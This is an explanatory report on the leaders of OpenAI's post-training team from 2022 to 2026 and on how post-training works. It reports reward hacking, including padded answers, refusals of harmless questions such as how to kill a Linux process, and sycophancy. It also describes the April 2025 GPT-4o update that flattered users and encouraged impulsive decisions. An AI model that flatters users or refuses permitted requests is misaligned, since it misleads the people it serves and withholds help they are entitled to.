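# Who has led post-training research at OpenAI, 2022–2025

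## What does the head of post-training at OpenAI do?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, first trains its models to predict text. A second round of training, called post-training, teaches them to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. As far as outsiders can tell, four people have led OpenAI's post-training team since 2022: John Schulman and Barret Zoph together, then Liam Fedus, then Max Schwarzer. The team does the last research work on a model before its public release, so its leader has a good deal of influence over how ChatGPT behaves.

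### From text predictor to assistant

Pre-training is the first and largest training stage. A developer gathers trillions of words of text from the web, books and code, and trains a model to predict what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. The resulting model contains a lot of information but is awkward to talk to. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert gives the example of an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. A model that has only been pre-trained adds George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A post-trained model gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

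Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. The classic method dates from early 2022, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI had turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Schulman was a co-author. The method has three steps, and about 40 contractors supplied the human judgment for it.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, which means training the model to imitate example answers. To train GPT-3 this way, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of which customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface.

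Next comes the reward model, a second model whose only job is to score answers. The contractors looked at between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and the reward model learned from such pairs across some 33,000 prompts. The mathematics is short. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

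P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean even odds. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers people actually chose get high probabilities.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. Together, the second and third steps are reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The algorithm was PPO, which Schulman and colleagues had published in 2017. In simplified form, it maximises

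score − β × (distance from the step-one model),

where β sets how heavily drift counts against the model. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. Push hard enough against an approximation and the training turns up answers that score well and are bad, which researchers call reward hacking. Lambert lists some of the usual symptoms: padding, because longer answers score higher; refusing harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer; and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they would like to hear.

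The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have stuck to a supplied text, the rate of invented material fell from 41% with GPT-3 to 21% with InstructGPT. Scores on some standard language tests dropped, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some pre-training back in.

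For every model, someone has to decide whose preferences it learns and which goals take priority when they conflict. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, says the model learned the preferences of OpenAI's contractors and researchers, not "human values" in any broader sense. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. When helpfulness conflicted with avoiding harm, the training favoured helpfulness to the user, while the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

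The largest addition to the recipe since then is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program verifies the result, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests, and no reward model has to predict a person's judgment. *The state of post-training in 2025*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, treats this as a third family of methods beside imitation and preference training. It estimates that post-training Meta's first Llama model in early 2023 cost well under $1 million, while Llama 3.1 in 2024 cost more than $50 million and took a team of about 200. For reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, post-training can take 40% or more of all the computing. These are an outsider's estimates, not OpenAI's own figures, but the upward trend is hard to doubt. By Lambert's account, the field had moved on by 2026 to training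 agents that carry out tasks over many steps.

The textbook term "post-training" probably covers more work than OpenAI's post-training team did, so the head of that team did not necessarily run all of it. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, traces the company's reasoning models to mid-2023 results from a research project called RLSlow. He does not describe RLSlow as the post-training team's work.

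### The team's remit and its place in the company

OpenAI describes its post-training team mainly in job postings. One, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training*, says the team is responsible for "training and improving pre-trained models" that will go into ChatGPT, future products and the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. The team does research "as a final step to prepare for real world deployment" and is expected to ensure that the models are "safe, efficient, and reliable". The posting mentions safety when describing the team but not when listing a new hire's duties, which are improving capability and performance, building evaluations, working with product teams and debugging code. The ideal candidate is keen on "product-driven research".

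By May 2025, the team included a more specialised group. OpenAI's *Research Scientist, Science of Post Training* (2025) assigns that group to advance RLHF and model alignment, which means getting models to pursue what their developers and users intend. Recruitment pages are weak evidence of a manager's daily work, and these describe the team rather than its head. Presumably the head sets the research agenda, settles disputes over what to train for, and is responsible for the resulting model.

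The name has since changed. In 2026, OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist- Personal AGI, Model Experience* repeated the old description almost word for word under a new heading. The Model Experience group within that "Personal AGI" team shapes ChatGPT's default character. A separate team works on agents. OpenAI's *Agent Post-Training, API & Power Users* covers the models behind Codex, the company's coding agent, and other products that operate computers. Its staff build practice environments and automatic graders, and they work with "safety/alignment partners", which suggests that the safety specialists belong to other teams.

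The head of post-training very likely reported to Bob McGrew until September 2024 and to Mark Chen afterwards, though this is inferred from their places in the hierarchy and OpenAI has not stated it directly. Fortune (2024) reported that Zoph was a vice president of research and McGrew was chief research officer when both announced their exits in September 2024. In his farewell note, which appears in Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup*, McGrew handed the research organisation to Chen as senior vice president, alongside Pachocki as chief scientist. Chen became chief research officer in March 2025. In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman gave him the job of advancing both capability and safety, and of tying research closely to product development.

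### How the job differs from running safety

OpenAI's safety teams have mostly had their own leaders. Lilian Weng ran safety systems until 2024, when Johannes Heidecke took over. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in 2023 with a pledge of 20% of its computing power, until both left and the company dissolved it in May 2024. A small mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam followed that September. OpenAI had disbanded it by February 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Schulman was the exception, taking over Leike's role in May 2024 while still co-leading post-training. OpenAI gave Schulman's title as head of alignment science, and Schulman held both jobs until leaving that August.

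The work is even harder to divide, because safety staff supplied some of what went into the training as well as some of the tests at the end. InstructGPT, the founding example of post-training at OpenAI, was a project of the company's Alignment team, with Leike as one of its two leads. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* notes that Heidecke's responsibilities included model alignment and rule-based rewards. Rule-based rewards, which score how well an answer keeps to written rules, are used in post-training.

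In July 2026 Chen moved the safety teams under Mia Glaese, until then vice president of research and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. WIRED, which saw the memo, reported that Heidecke was leaving and that Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems. Chen argued that safety staff needed to be involved earlier because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner. According to The Next Web, critics say a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product. Both could be right, because early involvement helps with problems that someone has thought to look for, while independence matters most when a researcher wants to release a model and somebody else has doubts.

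The new arrangement was still unsettled a month later. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired account of a "messy reorganization" of the alignment teams. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

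### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Post-training matters for safety even when nobody is trying to misuse a model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, for example, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published two post-mortems. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days and attributed the fault to too much weight on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin" and much preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company trains and tests its updates.

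By that account, reinforcement learning at OpenAI uses several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

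Suppose a user proposes a bad business plan. In this example, with invented scores, an honest answer gets 8 on the primary signal and 3 on expected thumbs-up, while a flattering one gets 5 and 9. The honest answer scores higher on the primary signal alone, but adding the two signals with equal weight puts the flattering answer ahead, 14 to 11, although nobody set out to train for flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it called its explanation an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". The thumbs signal is the main suspected cause, but the company has shown no experiment that isolates its effect.

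OpenAI ran its usual checks before releasing the update. Automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality looked generally good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI measured hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

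OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said that the model felt slightly off. Some worried more about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to its experts' vague unease, chiefly because the trial users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was bound to be weak evidence about sycophancy because it largely measured whether users approved of the answers, and a model that has learned to win approval will do well on it.

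The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In May 2025 it promised to block launches over behaviour problems, such as deception or personality issues, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even minor updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI had already promised in its first post-mortem to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

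OpenAI did not say in either post who was responsible for the update. Fedus had left in March, and the earliest evidence of Schwarzer in the role is from August, so attributing the update to either of them would be guesswork.

### Names and dates

Schulman's departure came first, in August 2024, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported at the time, and Zoph's followed seven weeks later.

| Head of post-training | Dates |
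|---|---|
| John Schulman (co-lead) | 2022 to August 2024 |
| Barret Zoph (co-lead) | 2022 to September 2024 |
| Liam Fedus | October 2024 to March 2025 |
| Max Schwarzer | In post by August 2025, left March 2026 |

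## Who built and led the team from 2022 to September 2024?

John Schulman and Barret Zoph built the post-training team around the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They most likely led it together until Schulman resigned on 5 August 2024, and Zoph then ran it alone for 51 days. The evidence that they led it jointly comes mainly from what the two men have written. Business Insider instead reported in October 2024 that Zoph took over only after Schulman left.

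### A co-founder and a newcomer

Schulman was one of OpenAI's eleven founders in late 2015. According to a biography from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), he studied physics at Caltech, briefly tried neuroscience at Berkeley, and took a doctorate there in computer science. His field was reinforcement learning, at first for robots. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had not quite convinced him that such models would change everything, and that he redirected his own work and his team's only after GPT-3.

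Zoph came from Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups. The publications on Zoph's homepage begin with machine translation, then turn to neural architecture search, which uses reinforcement learning to design neural networks. One network proposes a design, researchers train and test it, and the design's accuracy becomes the reward that shapes the next proposal. RLHF uses a similar loop, but the reward is a reward model's score instead of measured accuracy.

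Zoph's later work at Google was on very large sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. With Liam Fedus, who would succeed him at OpenAI, and Noam Shazeer, he trained what they described as the first language model with a trillion parameters. Sparse models were unstable in training and awkward to fine-tune, and in 2022 Zoph published a paper with Fedus on fixing both problems. So he already knew something about what can go wrong when a developer adapts a very large pre-trained model to a particular task.

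### How a side project became ChatGPT

In 2022 OpenAI had two approaches to making a language model useful, instruction following and chat. Instruction following was better established, and customers were already using the InstructGPT models that came out of it. Schulman came to chat through WebGPT, an earlier project that answered questions by browsing the web. People who get an answer tend to ask a follow-up, and sometimes the model should ask what they meant. Schulman told Patel that after the first version, it was clear the next one should hold a conversation.

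The chat assistant took most of 2022 to build. It was based on GPT-3.5, which had finished training at the beginning of that year. The assistant could also browse the web, but Schulman's group put less emphasis on browsing after finding that the model's built-in knowledge was sufficient. Friends and family tried the assistant while the group considered a public release.

Then GPT-4 finished training in August. The first fine-tuned versions came out of the instruction-following work, and they were so good that people "forgot about chat for a little while". But they also made things up and occasionally produced what Schulman called "pretty unhinged outputs". His group kept developing the chat models and eventually mixed the chat and instruction data to get the strengths of both.

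Chat examples were easier for contractors to write than continuations of a text. Most people have a fair idea of how a helpful robot should answer a question, but a contractor who has to continue a piece of text "in a nice or helpful way" does not really know what to write, and another contractor will write something else. Schulman thought the chat model ended up with a more coherent personality as a result.

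Some corrections needed little data. Early versions of the model would falsely respond that they had sent an email or called an Uber. Schulman's group added examples of the model responding that it could not do such things. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples were enough to change its behaviour, even for abilities the examples didn't mention.

Schulman thought anyone able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have got "decently close" to ChatGPT, but not by training once on answers written by people. They would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers and trained it again, because a model learns more easily from text it could plausibly have produced.

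Zoph missed most of this. In his farewell note, which Neowin printed in full, he wrote that he had joined "right before ChatGPT" and had helped build the post-training team "from scratch with John Schulman and others". Whether "right before" means weeks or a few months, Schulman has a much stronger claim to credit for the original ChatGPT, but the two share the claim to the team that came out of it. "From scratch" also seems overstated, since the methods, much of the data and many of the people were already at OpenAI. The new part was presumably having a single permanent team for work that separate projects had been doing.

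That team's main job for the next year and a half was to keep improving models that had already been pre-trained. Patel put it to Schulman that the GPT-4 of May 2024 scored about 100 points higher than the original on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. By the standard formula, the newer version should then win a head-to-head comparison with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 0.64,

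or roughly 16 times in 25. Schulman credited most of the gain to post-training. He listed better data, more data, repeated rounds of releasing a model and learning from its use, and changes in what the team asked its human annotators to do. He was of course praising his own team, but few people were in a better position to know.

### The GPT-4 credits

OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report, published in March 2023, lists Schulman as "Overall lead" and Zoph as "Overall training lead" under "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment". Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe, who had led InstructGPT, were the alignment co-leads.

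These credits are the best evidence from the time, since both men's accounts date from 2024 or later, when they were summing up a job that had gone very well. The credits confirm that, within a few months of arriving, Zoph was running this stage of training for the company's most important model. They also suggest the partnership was not quite equal at first, because "Overall lead" sounds like the bigger job.

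But the credits describe one project and give no reporting lines, and the heading is not "post-training". Leike is listed in a section that Schulman led overall, which does not mean that Schulman was his manager. The credits also do not show when post-training became a formal team, or who had the final say when Schulman and Zoph disagreed.

### One leader or two?

Business Insider reported in October 2024 that Zoph took over post-training that August, when Schulman left, and that the team had three leaders in six months. The third was Fedus. The article gives the impression that Schulman had been the sole head and Zoph a short-lived replacement.

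Schulman and Zoph both describe it differently. According to Schulman's Stanford biography, he co-led the team from 2022 to 2024. He almost certainly wrote the biography himself, because it switches from "he" to "I" in the middle of a sentence. Zoph wrote that he had built the team and had the chance to "run" it, without indicating that he had started running it only seven weeks earlier. Both men had an interest in how their roles were described. But when people misdescribe their own careers, they usually claim too much credit, and Schulman was sharing credit for a job he could have claimed as his alone.

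Journalists mostly described whichever man they were writing about as the team's leader. Patel introduced Schulman in May 2024 as the person who "leads the post-training team". That September, Palazzolo and Huang, in *A Flurry of Leadership Departures at OpenAI; Meta Flexes Its Advantage*, called Zoph "head of post-training". CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To ‘Gain New Perspectives’* reported, more carefully, that Schulman "helped lead" the team.

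The simplest explanation is that Schulman and Zoph led the team together until August, when Zoph became its only leader, and that Business Insider described this change misleadingly. Zoph may instead have inherited the formal title from Schulman in August, which would fit the GPT-4 credits, but even so he was not new to the job. Zoph's homepage gives his title as vice president of research for post-training, with a team working on "alignment, tool use, evaluations, ChatGPT, Search, multi-modality and much more". The page is marked "Last update: February 2023", but that line may be older than the text around it, so it can't be used to date the title.

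### Schulman's second job

The arrangement had already come under strain in May 2024, when Schulman took on Leike's job as well as his own. Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May. Leike's last day was 16 May, according to his post reproduced in Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (2024). In it, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Verge named Schulman as Leike's replacement that week, in a story copied by Techyes. Schulman was a reassuring choice for the company because he had backed Altman during the board's failed attempt to remove him in November 2023.

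The move was official by 28 May, when OpenAI (2024) used Schulman's new title in announcing a Safety and Security Committee that included him. On the same day, Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024) cited a source who said Schulman had an "expanded portfolio", which covered both the safety of current models and the long-term problem of controlling systems more capable than people.

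Zoph probably did not formally take sole charge of post-training as a result. Schulman's expanded portfolio suggests that he added the new duties to his old ones, and neither he nor OpenAI announced that he was giving anything up. But he was now co-leading one large team, leading another research programme and serving on a committee with 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Zoph very likely took on more of the daily work, though there is no record of how they divided it.

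### Why Schulman left

Schulman held the combined job for less than three months. He announced his resignation on X on the evening of Monday 5 August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Joins Anthropic*. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024) dated the post to 6 August, presumably because of the time difference with Ireland. At that point, the safety committee had three weeks left of its 90 days.

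He said he was leaving for Anthropic, the rival lab that makes the Claude models, to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to "hands-on technical work". Leike had moved there in May. In a passage that Silicon Republic quoted, he wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area".

Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* summarised a Wall Street Journal article of 27 September in which employees described rushed launches and inadequate safety testing. The article counted more than 20 departures of researchers and executives that year. According to Beebom's account of the Journal's reporting, Schulman was frustrated by internal conflicts and the company's drift from its original mission, and disappointed that OpenAI had failed to bring Sutskever back. Altman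 and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had tried to persuade Sutskever to return. He suggested at one point that he would, but Brockman then told him the offer was off.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Schulman denied only that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research, and he could have been satisfied with that support but still tired of the infighting. People also rarely criticize their employer in a farewell note. Disappointment over Sutskever cannot fully explain his departure, because he took on Leike's job after Sutskever had resigned and stayed until August. His wish for hands-on work is plausible, since he had spent the summer with two management jobs and a committee. His stated reasons were most likely true but incomplete, though the evidence for any others is thin.

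### Why Zoph left

Zoph followed on Wednesday 25 September 2024. Maginative (2024) reported that his exit and McGrew's became public hours after Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced hers.

Zoph explained even less in his note than Schulman had. He wrote that it felt like "a natural point" to look for something new, and that the decision was a personal one about "the next phase of my career". Schulman had used the same phrase in August and had also called his decision personal, so the wording is probably a courtesy. Zoph thanked Altman, Brockman and especially McGrew, who had been his manager, and mentioned no disagreement over safety or anything else. He added that the post-training team had many talented leaders and was "in good hands".

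Altman told staff that Murati, McGrew and Zoph had decided to leave "independently of each other and amicably". In the same note, which Neowin also printed, he said that Murati had told him only that morning and that it then made sense to announce everything at once for a smooth handover. If that is right, management chose the shared date, and outsiders cannot infer from it whether the three acted together. But Altman was not a neutral party, and Fortune (2024) counted only two of the eleven co-founders, including him, as still working at OpenAI full-time. The note named a successor to McGrew but none to Zoph.

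Zoph next became chief technology officer of Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, which makes the word "independently" a little harder to take at face value. It does not prove that the two had planned this before resigning, since Murati had been one of his most senior colleagues and people who leave a company in the same week often talk afterward.

### After OpenAI

Schulman and Zoph appeared together once more before they became colleagues again, at a Stanford seminar on 28 January 2025 called *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training*. According to the abstract on the event page, Stanford HAI's *John Schulman and Barret Zoph* (2025), they planned to trace ChatGPT from its first prototypes to a large-scale product and explain how OpenAI had tuned it for conversation and dealt with alignment problems. They also planned to discuss open problems, including how to keep the model factually accurate.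 The organisers billed Zoph as an OpenAI vice president although he had resigned four months earlier, so event listings are not reliable evidence of when someone held a post.

Nine days after the seminar, Fortune (2025) reported that Schulman was leaving Anthropic for Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, citing two people with first-hand knowledge of the move. Both founders of OpenAI's post-training team were now at Murati's company. Schulman had worked on language model alignment at Anthropic for six months. Neither he nor Murati's spokesperson commented to Fortune.

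Zoph's time as chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab lasted less than a year. In January 2026 Murati announced that the company had "parted ways" with him and would replace him. Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* reported that two other former OpenAI employees, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, went back with him. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, welcomed all three in a post that Techyes quoted. Zoph led OpenAI's sales to businesses instead of returning to his old team. He left again in June 2026 and had moved to Google by August, according to press reports that month.

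## Who led the team from October 2024, and who came after?

Liam Fedus took over post-training in October 2024, a few weeks after Zoph resigned, and left the following March. Max Schwarzer was in charge by August 2025 and stayed until March 2026. There is no public record of who ran the team in the months between them, or of whether it has had a single head since Schwarzer left.

### From particle physics to ChatGPT

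Fedus came to machine learning through physics. According to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese write-up of a podcast interview with him, he grew up in rural Maine and studied physics at MIT, where he worked on a dark matter detector. The work involved inferring each particle's direction and energy from the detector's raw output, which is a machine learning problem. He worked on much the same problem as a graduate student in San Diego, reconstructing particle tracks for CERN, the European physics laboratory. He concluded that advancing the methods required working at one of the leading AI groups.

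Fedus had also tried to generate text with a pair of competing networks, in which one produces samples and the other learns to detect the fakes. Such pairs are unstable in training, especially on text. Because words are separate units, the second network cannot pass back a smooth signal for adjusting the first, so training also has the problems of reinforcement learning. Fedus emailed Ian Goodfellow, then a researcher at Google, and the reply convinced him to join the researchers there. He started as a Google intern in 2016, studying yeast cells, then moved to Google Brain and did a doctorate in Montreal. During those years he developed a trillion-parameter model with Zoph and Shazeer.

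On Liam Fedus's first day at OpenAI, Greg Brockman showed him and the other new recruits GPT-4, which had just finished training. That puts his arrival at around August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT's launch. The press usually calls Fedus a co-creator of ChatGPT, which is fair, but Schulman's group had already been building the chat assistant for much of that year when he joined.

Fedus recalled that staff discussed turning GPT-4 into a writing bot, a coding bot or a meeting bot that would take notes and send out to-do lists. Schulman settled the matter by insisting on a general chatbot. Fedus estimated that about 90% of the friends and relatives who tried GPT-4 did not like it much, though 5% to 10% used it every day and complained whenever an update changed it. When staff guessed how many users ChatGPT would attract, the highest guess was a million.

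### The promotion

McKay's *Liam Fedus to Lead Post-Training at OpenAI as Luke Metz Departs* described Fedus as a key figure in OpenAI's reasoning models who was taking over Zoph's old role. The news came out just as Metz, a senior researcher, announced he was leaving. When Fedus left, McKay's *OpenAI’s Post-Training Head Liam Fedus Departs to Launch AI-Powered Materials Science Startup* named Metz as Fedus's predecessor. That was almost certainly a mistake, since McKay's earlier article and 机器之心 both name Zoph.

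Fedus's promotion may have been unpopular. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's research organisation was "in upheaval" afterwards and that several researchers had asked to switch teams. The summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites does not name the researchers or give their reasons. They may have objected to Fedus, but some people would probably have wanted to move whoever got the job, because the team had lost both its founders in under two months and rival companies were competing harder for researchers that year.

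Fedus told his interviewer that he was proudest of bringing reasoning models into chat. The team had to train the model to judge how long to think, so that it wouldn't spend three minutes answering "How are you?" They also had to train it to reason differently for different kinds of tasks, such as planning an essay and solving an equation.

He was also pleased with the team's use of user feedback, especially with finding predictable relationships between the amount of feedback and the resulting improvement. A month after he left, OpenAI released the sycophantic update, which drew on users' thumbs-up ratings, but no public source connects his work to those ratings.

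### The o1 credits

Fedus and Schwarzer came to the job from reasoning research. In its published credits for o1, OpenAI listed Fedus as one of seven people under "Leadership" for that research, alongside Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen. It listed Schwarzer among 21 "Foundational Contributors", along with Ilya Sutskever. It listed Zoph under "Executive Leadership" with the word "organization" after his name, which suggests that he managed the people more than the research. Schulman is not on the list.

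So the succession followed OpenAI's technical priorities. Schulman had become known at OpenAI for his work on reinforcement learning and then chat. Fedus had worked on both ChatGPT and o1, and Schwarzer's best-known work was on o1 and its successors. The credits don't show how much Fedus or Schwarzer contributed, because OpenAI listed names alphabetically without describing anyone's tasks.

The change also affected what the training rewarded. Fedus said that reward models built on human preferences mostly capture style, intent and form, and are not sensitive to whether an answer is correct. Training on tasks with checkable answers avoids this problem in mathematics and code, but it helps less with personal conversations, such as one about a divorce. The head of post-training therefore still needed human preferences as well as checkable tasks.

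### Why Fedus left

Fedus announced his departure in March 2025. "My undergrad was in physics and I'm keen to apply this technology there," he wrote on X, in a statement McKay quoted. He added that OpenAI was "planning to invest in and partner with my new company" because it considered AI for science one of its most important areas. The Decoder's *OpenAI's post-training chief William Fedus departs to launch science startup* gave the same account, based on an internal memo. A spokesperson confirmed his departure to The Information.

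Fedus's departure is the easiest of these to explain, because the reason he gave fits what he had done before Google and what he has done since. McKay described a wider run of defections, serious enough that the investor Josh Kushner reportedly gave OpenAI's employees a presentation on how much money they stood to lose by leaving. But there is no report of a quarrel between Fedus and the company.

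OpenAI probably did not invest in his start-up's first funding round. SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had considered investing. Neither Wilson Sonsini, the start-up's law firm on the deal, nor 机器之心 named OpenAI among the investors. OpenAI may still have taken a small or later stake, as published lists of investors are rarely complete.

### Periodic Labs

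Fedus founded the company, Periodic Labs, with Ekin Dogus Cubuk in May 2025. Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026) gives Cubuk's title as co-chief executive. The two had met at Google Brain, and Cubuk later led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind. He led DeepMind's work on GNoME, a system that predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures in 2023 and picked out 380,000 as likely to be stable. GNoME did not make any of the crystals or use a language model.

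Periodic wants to close that gap by changing the reward. ChatGPT learned from a model of what people prefer, whereas Periodic's models are supposed to learn from laboratory experiments. Maini (2026) described the intended loop in *Periodic Labs*. A model reads the literature and runs simulations to narrow down the candidates. Robots mix powdered ingredients and heat them until they react, instruments measure the product, and the result goes back into training. If the simulation and the experiment disagree, the experimental result takes precedence.

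Fedus argues that published papers cannot replace such a laboratory. Two groups may run the same experiment and get different results, papers leave out crucial details, and hardly anyone publishes a failure. Periodic therefore records what each experiment was meant to test and how it turned out. It once asked its scientists to wear GoPro cameras around the lab, but they did not like this, and the company switched to voice recordings and uploaded notebooks.

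Periodic says it wants to find a material that superconducts, or carries current without resistance, at much higher temperatures than today's superconductors. The highest temperature its founders cite at ordinary pressure is about 135 kelvin, or −138°C, and researchers have been trying to improve on such figures for decades. Meanwhile, Periodic sells its technology to manufacturers, and by March 2026 it reportedly had customers in the semiconductor industry and some revenue. Maini warned that the business depends on whether a model trained on superconductors works well on customers' unrelated problems, which the founders acknowledge is an open question.

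Periodic raised $300 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $1.3 billion. The following spring, it was in advanced talks to raise at least $500 million more, according to *Periodic Labs Hits $7.5B Valuation, Raises $500M for AI Science*, gentic.news' summary of Forbes reporting. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists a $750 million round at a valuation of $7.5 billion, dated 3 June 2026 and led by the investment firm AMP. Maini still described the round as unconfirmed nine days later, but Forge gives a share price and a share count that multiply to $750 million, so the deal very likely closed. Forge puts the company's total funding at $1.07 billion.

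In September 2026 Periodic released its first model, Neon, which has about a trillion parameters. The company post-trained it on data from its own laboratory in Menlo Park to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns, which show how the atoms in a sample are arranged. This helps a laboratory check the materials it makes, but it is still far from discovering a new superconductor. Periodic reported that Neon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic itself built.

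### March to August 2025

OpenAI did not publicly name a successor when Fedus left. Schwarzer is the obvious candidate to have led the team for at least part of the next five months. He spoke for GPT-5's post-training on its launch day, 7 August 2025, and The Times of India's *OpenAI VP leaves hours after Sam Altman’s Pentagon deal, joins Anthropic* credits him with leading the team that delivered GPT-5. Preparing a flagship model takes much longer than a week, so he had probably already been in charge for some time.

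That does not establish when Schwarzer started. Somebody else could have begun the work on GPT-5, or several people could have shared the job after Fedus left. exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026) quotes passages from his farewell post, but none of them gives the date of his appointment. The gap matters because the sycophantic update came in the middle of it.

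### Schwarzer and the Model Behavior team

Schwarzer had worked at Google Brain and Google DeepMind before OpenAI. The Times of India reported that he led the post-training of o1 and o3 before heading the whole team, which then produced GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

Schwarzer's job grew within weeks of GPT-5's launch. In an August memo, Chen moved the Model Behavior team of roughly 14 researchers into post-training, where they would report to Schwarzer, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. TechCrunch called him the "Post Training lead", and OpenAI confirmed the changes. Joanne Jang, the team's founder, left it to start OAI Labs, a research group inside OpenAI that would invent new ways for people to work with AI.

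The Model Behavior team was small but influential. According to Zero G Talent, it had worked on every OpenAI model since GPT-4, shaping ChatGPT's tone and how readily the model disagreed with users. Post-training had always affected these traits, since every reward changes a model's manner to some degree, but a separate team with its own leader had specialised in them. After the merger, Schwarzer was responsible for both the personality and the rest of the training.

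There was a good case for the merger, because a personality team that does not control the rewards can spend months on a model's manner and then have someone else's training run undo the work. The merger also had a potential drawback. As the head of her own team, Jang could argue for the model's character, whereas her former colleagues now had to persuade a manager who was also responsible for coding scores and release dates. TechCrunch did not report how Schwarzer handled such conflicts.

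### Why Schwarzer left

Schwarzer announced his move to Anthropic on X on 3 March 2026. He wrote that he wanted to "get back into the weeds in RL [reinforcement learning] research" and had been thinking about returning to technical work "for quite some time". He added that many of the people he most trusted and respected had gone to Anthropic, and that he admired its "talent, research taste and values". His wish for hands-on work is easy to believe, since he gave up a vice-presidency to become a member of technical staff. Schulman had given a very similar reason when he left for Anthropic 19 months earlier.

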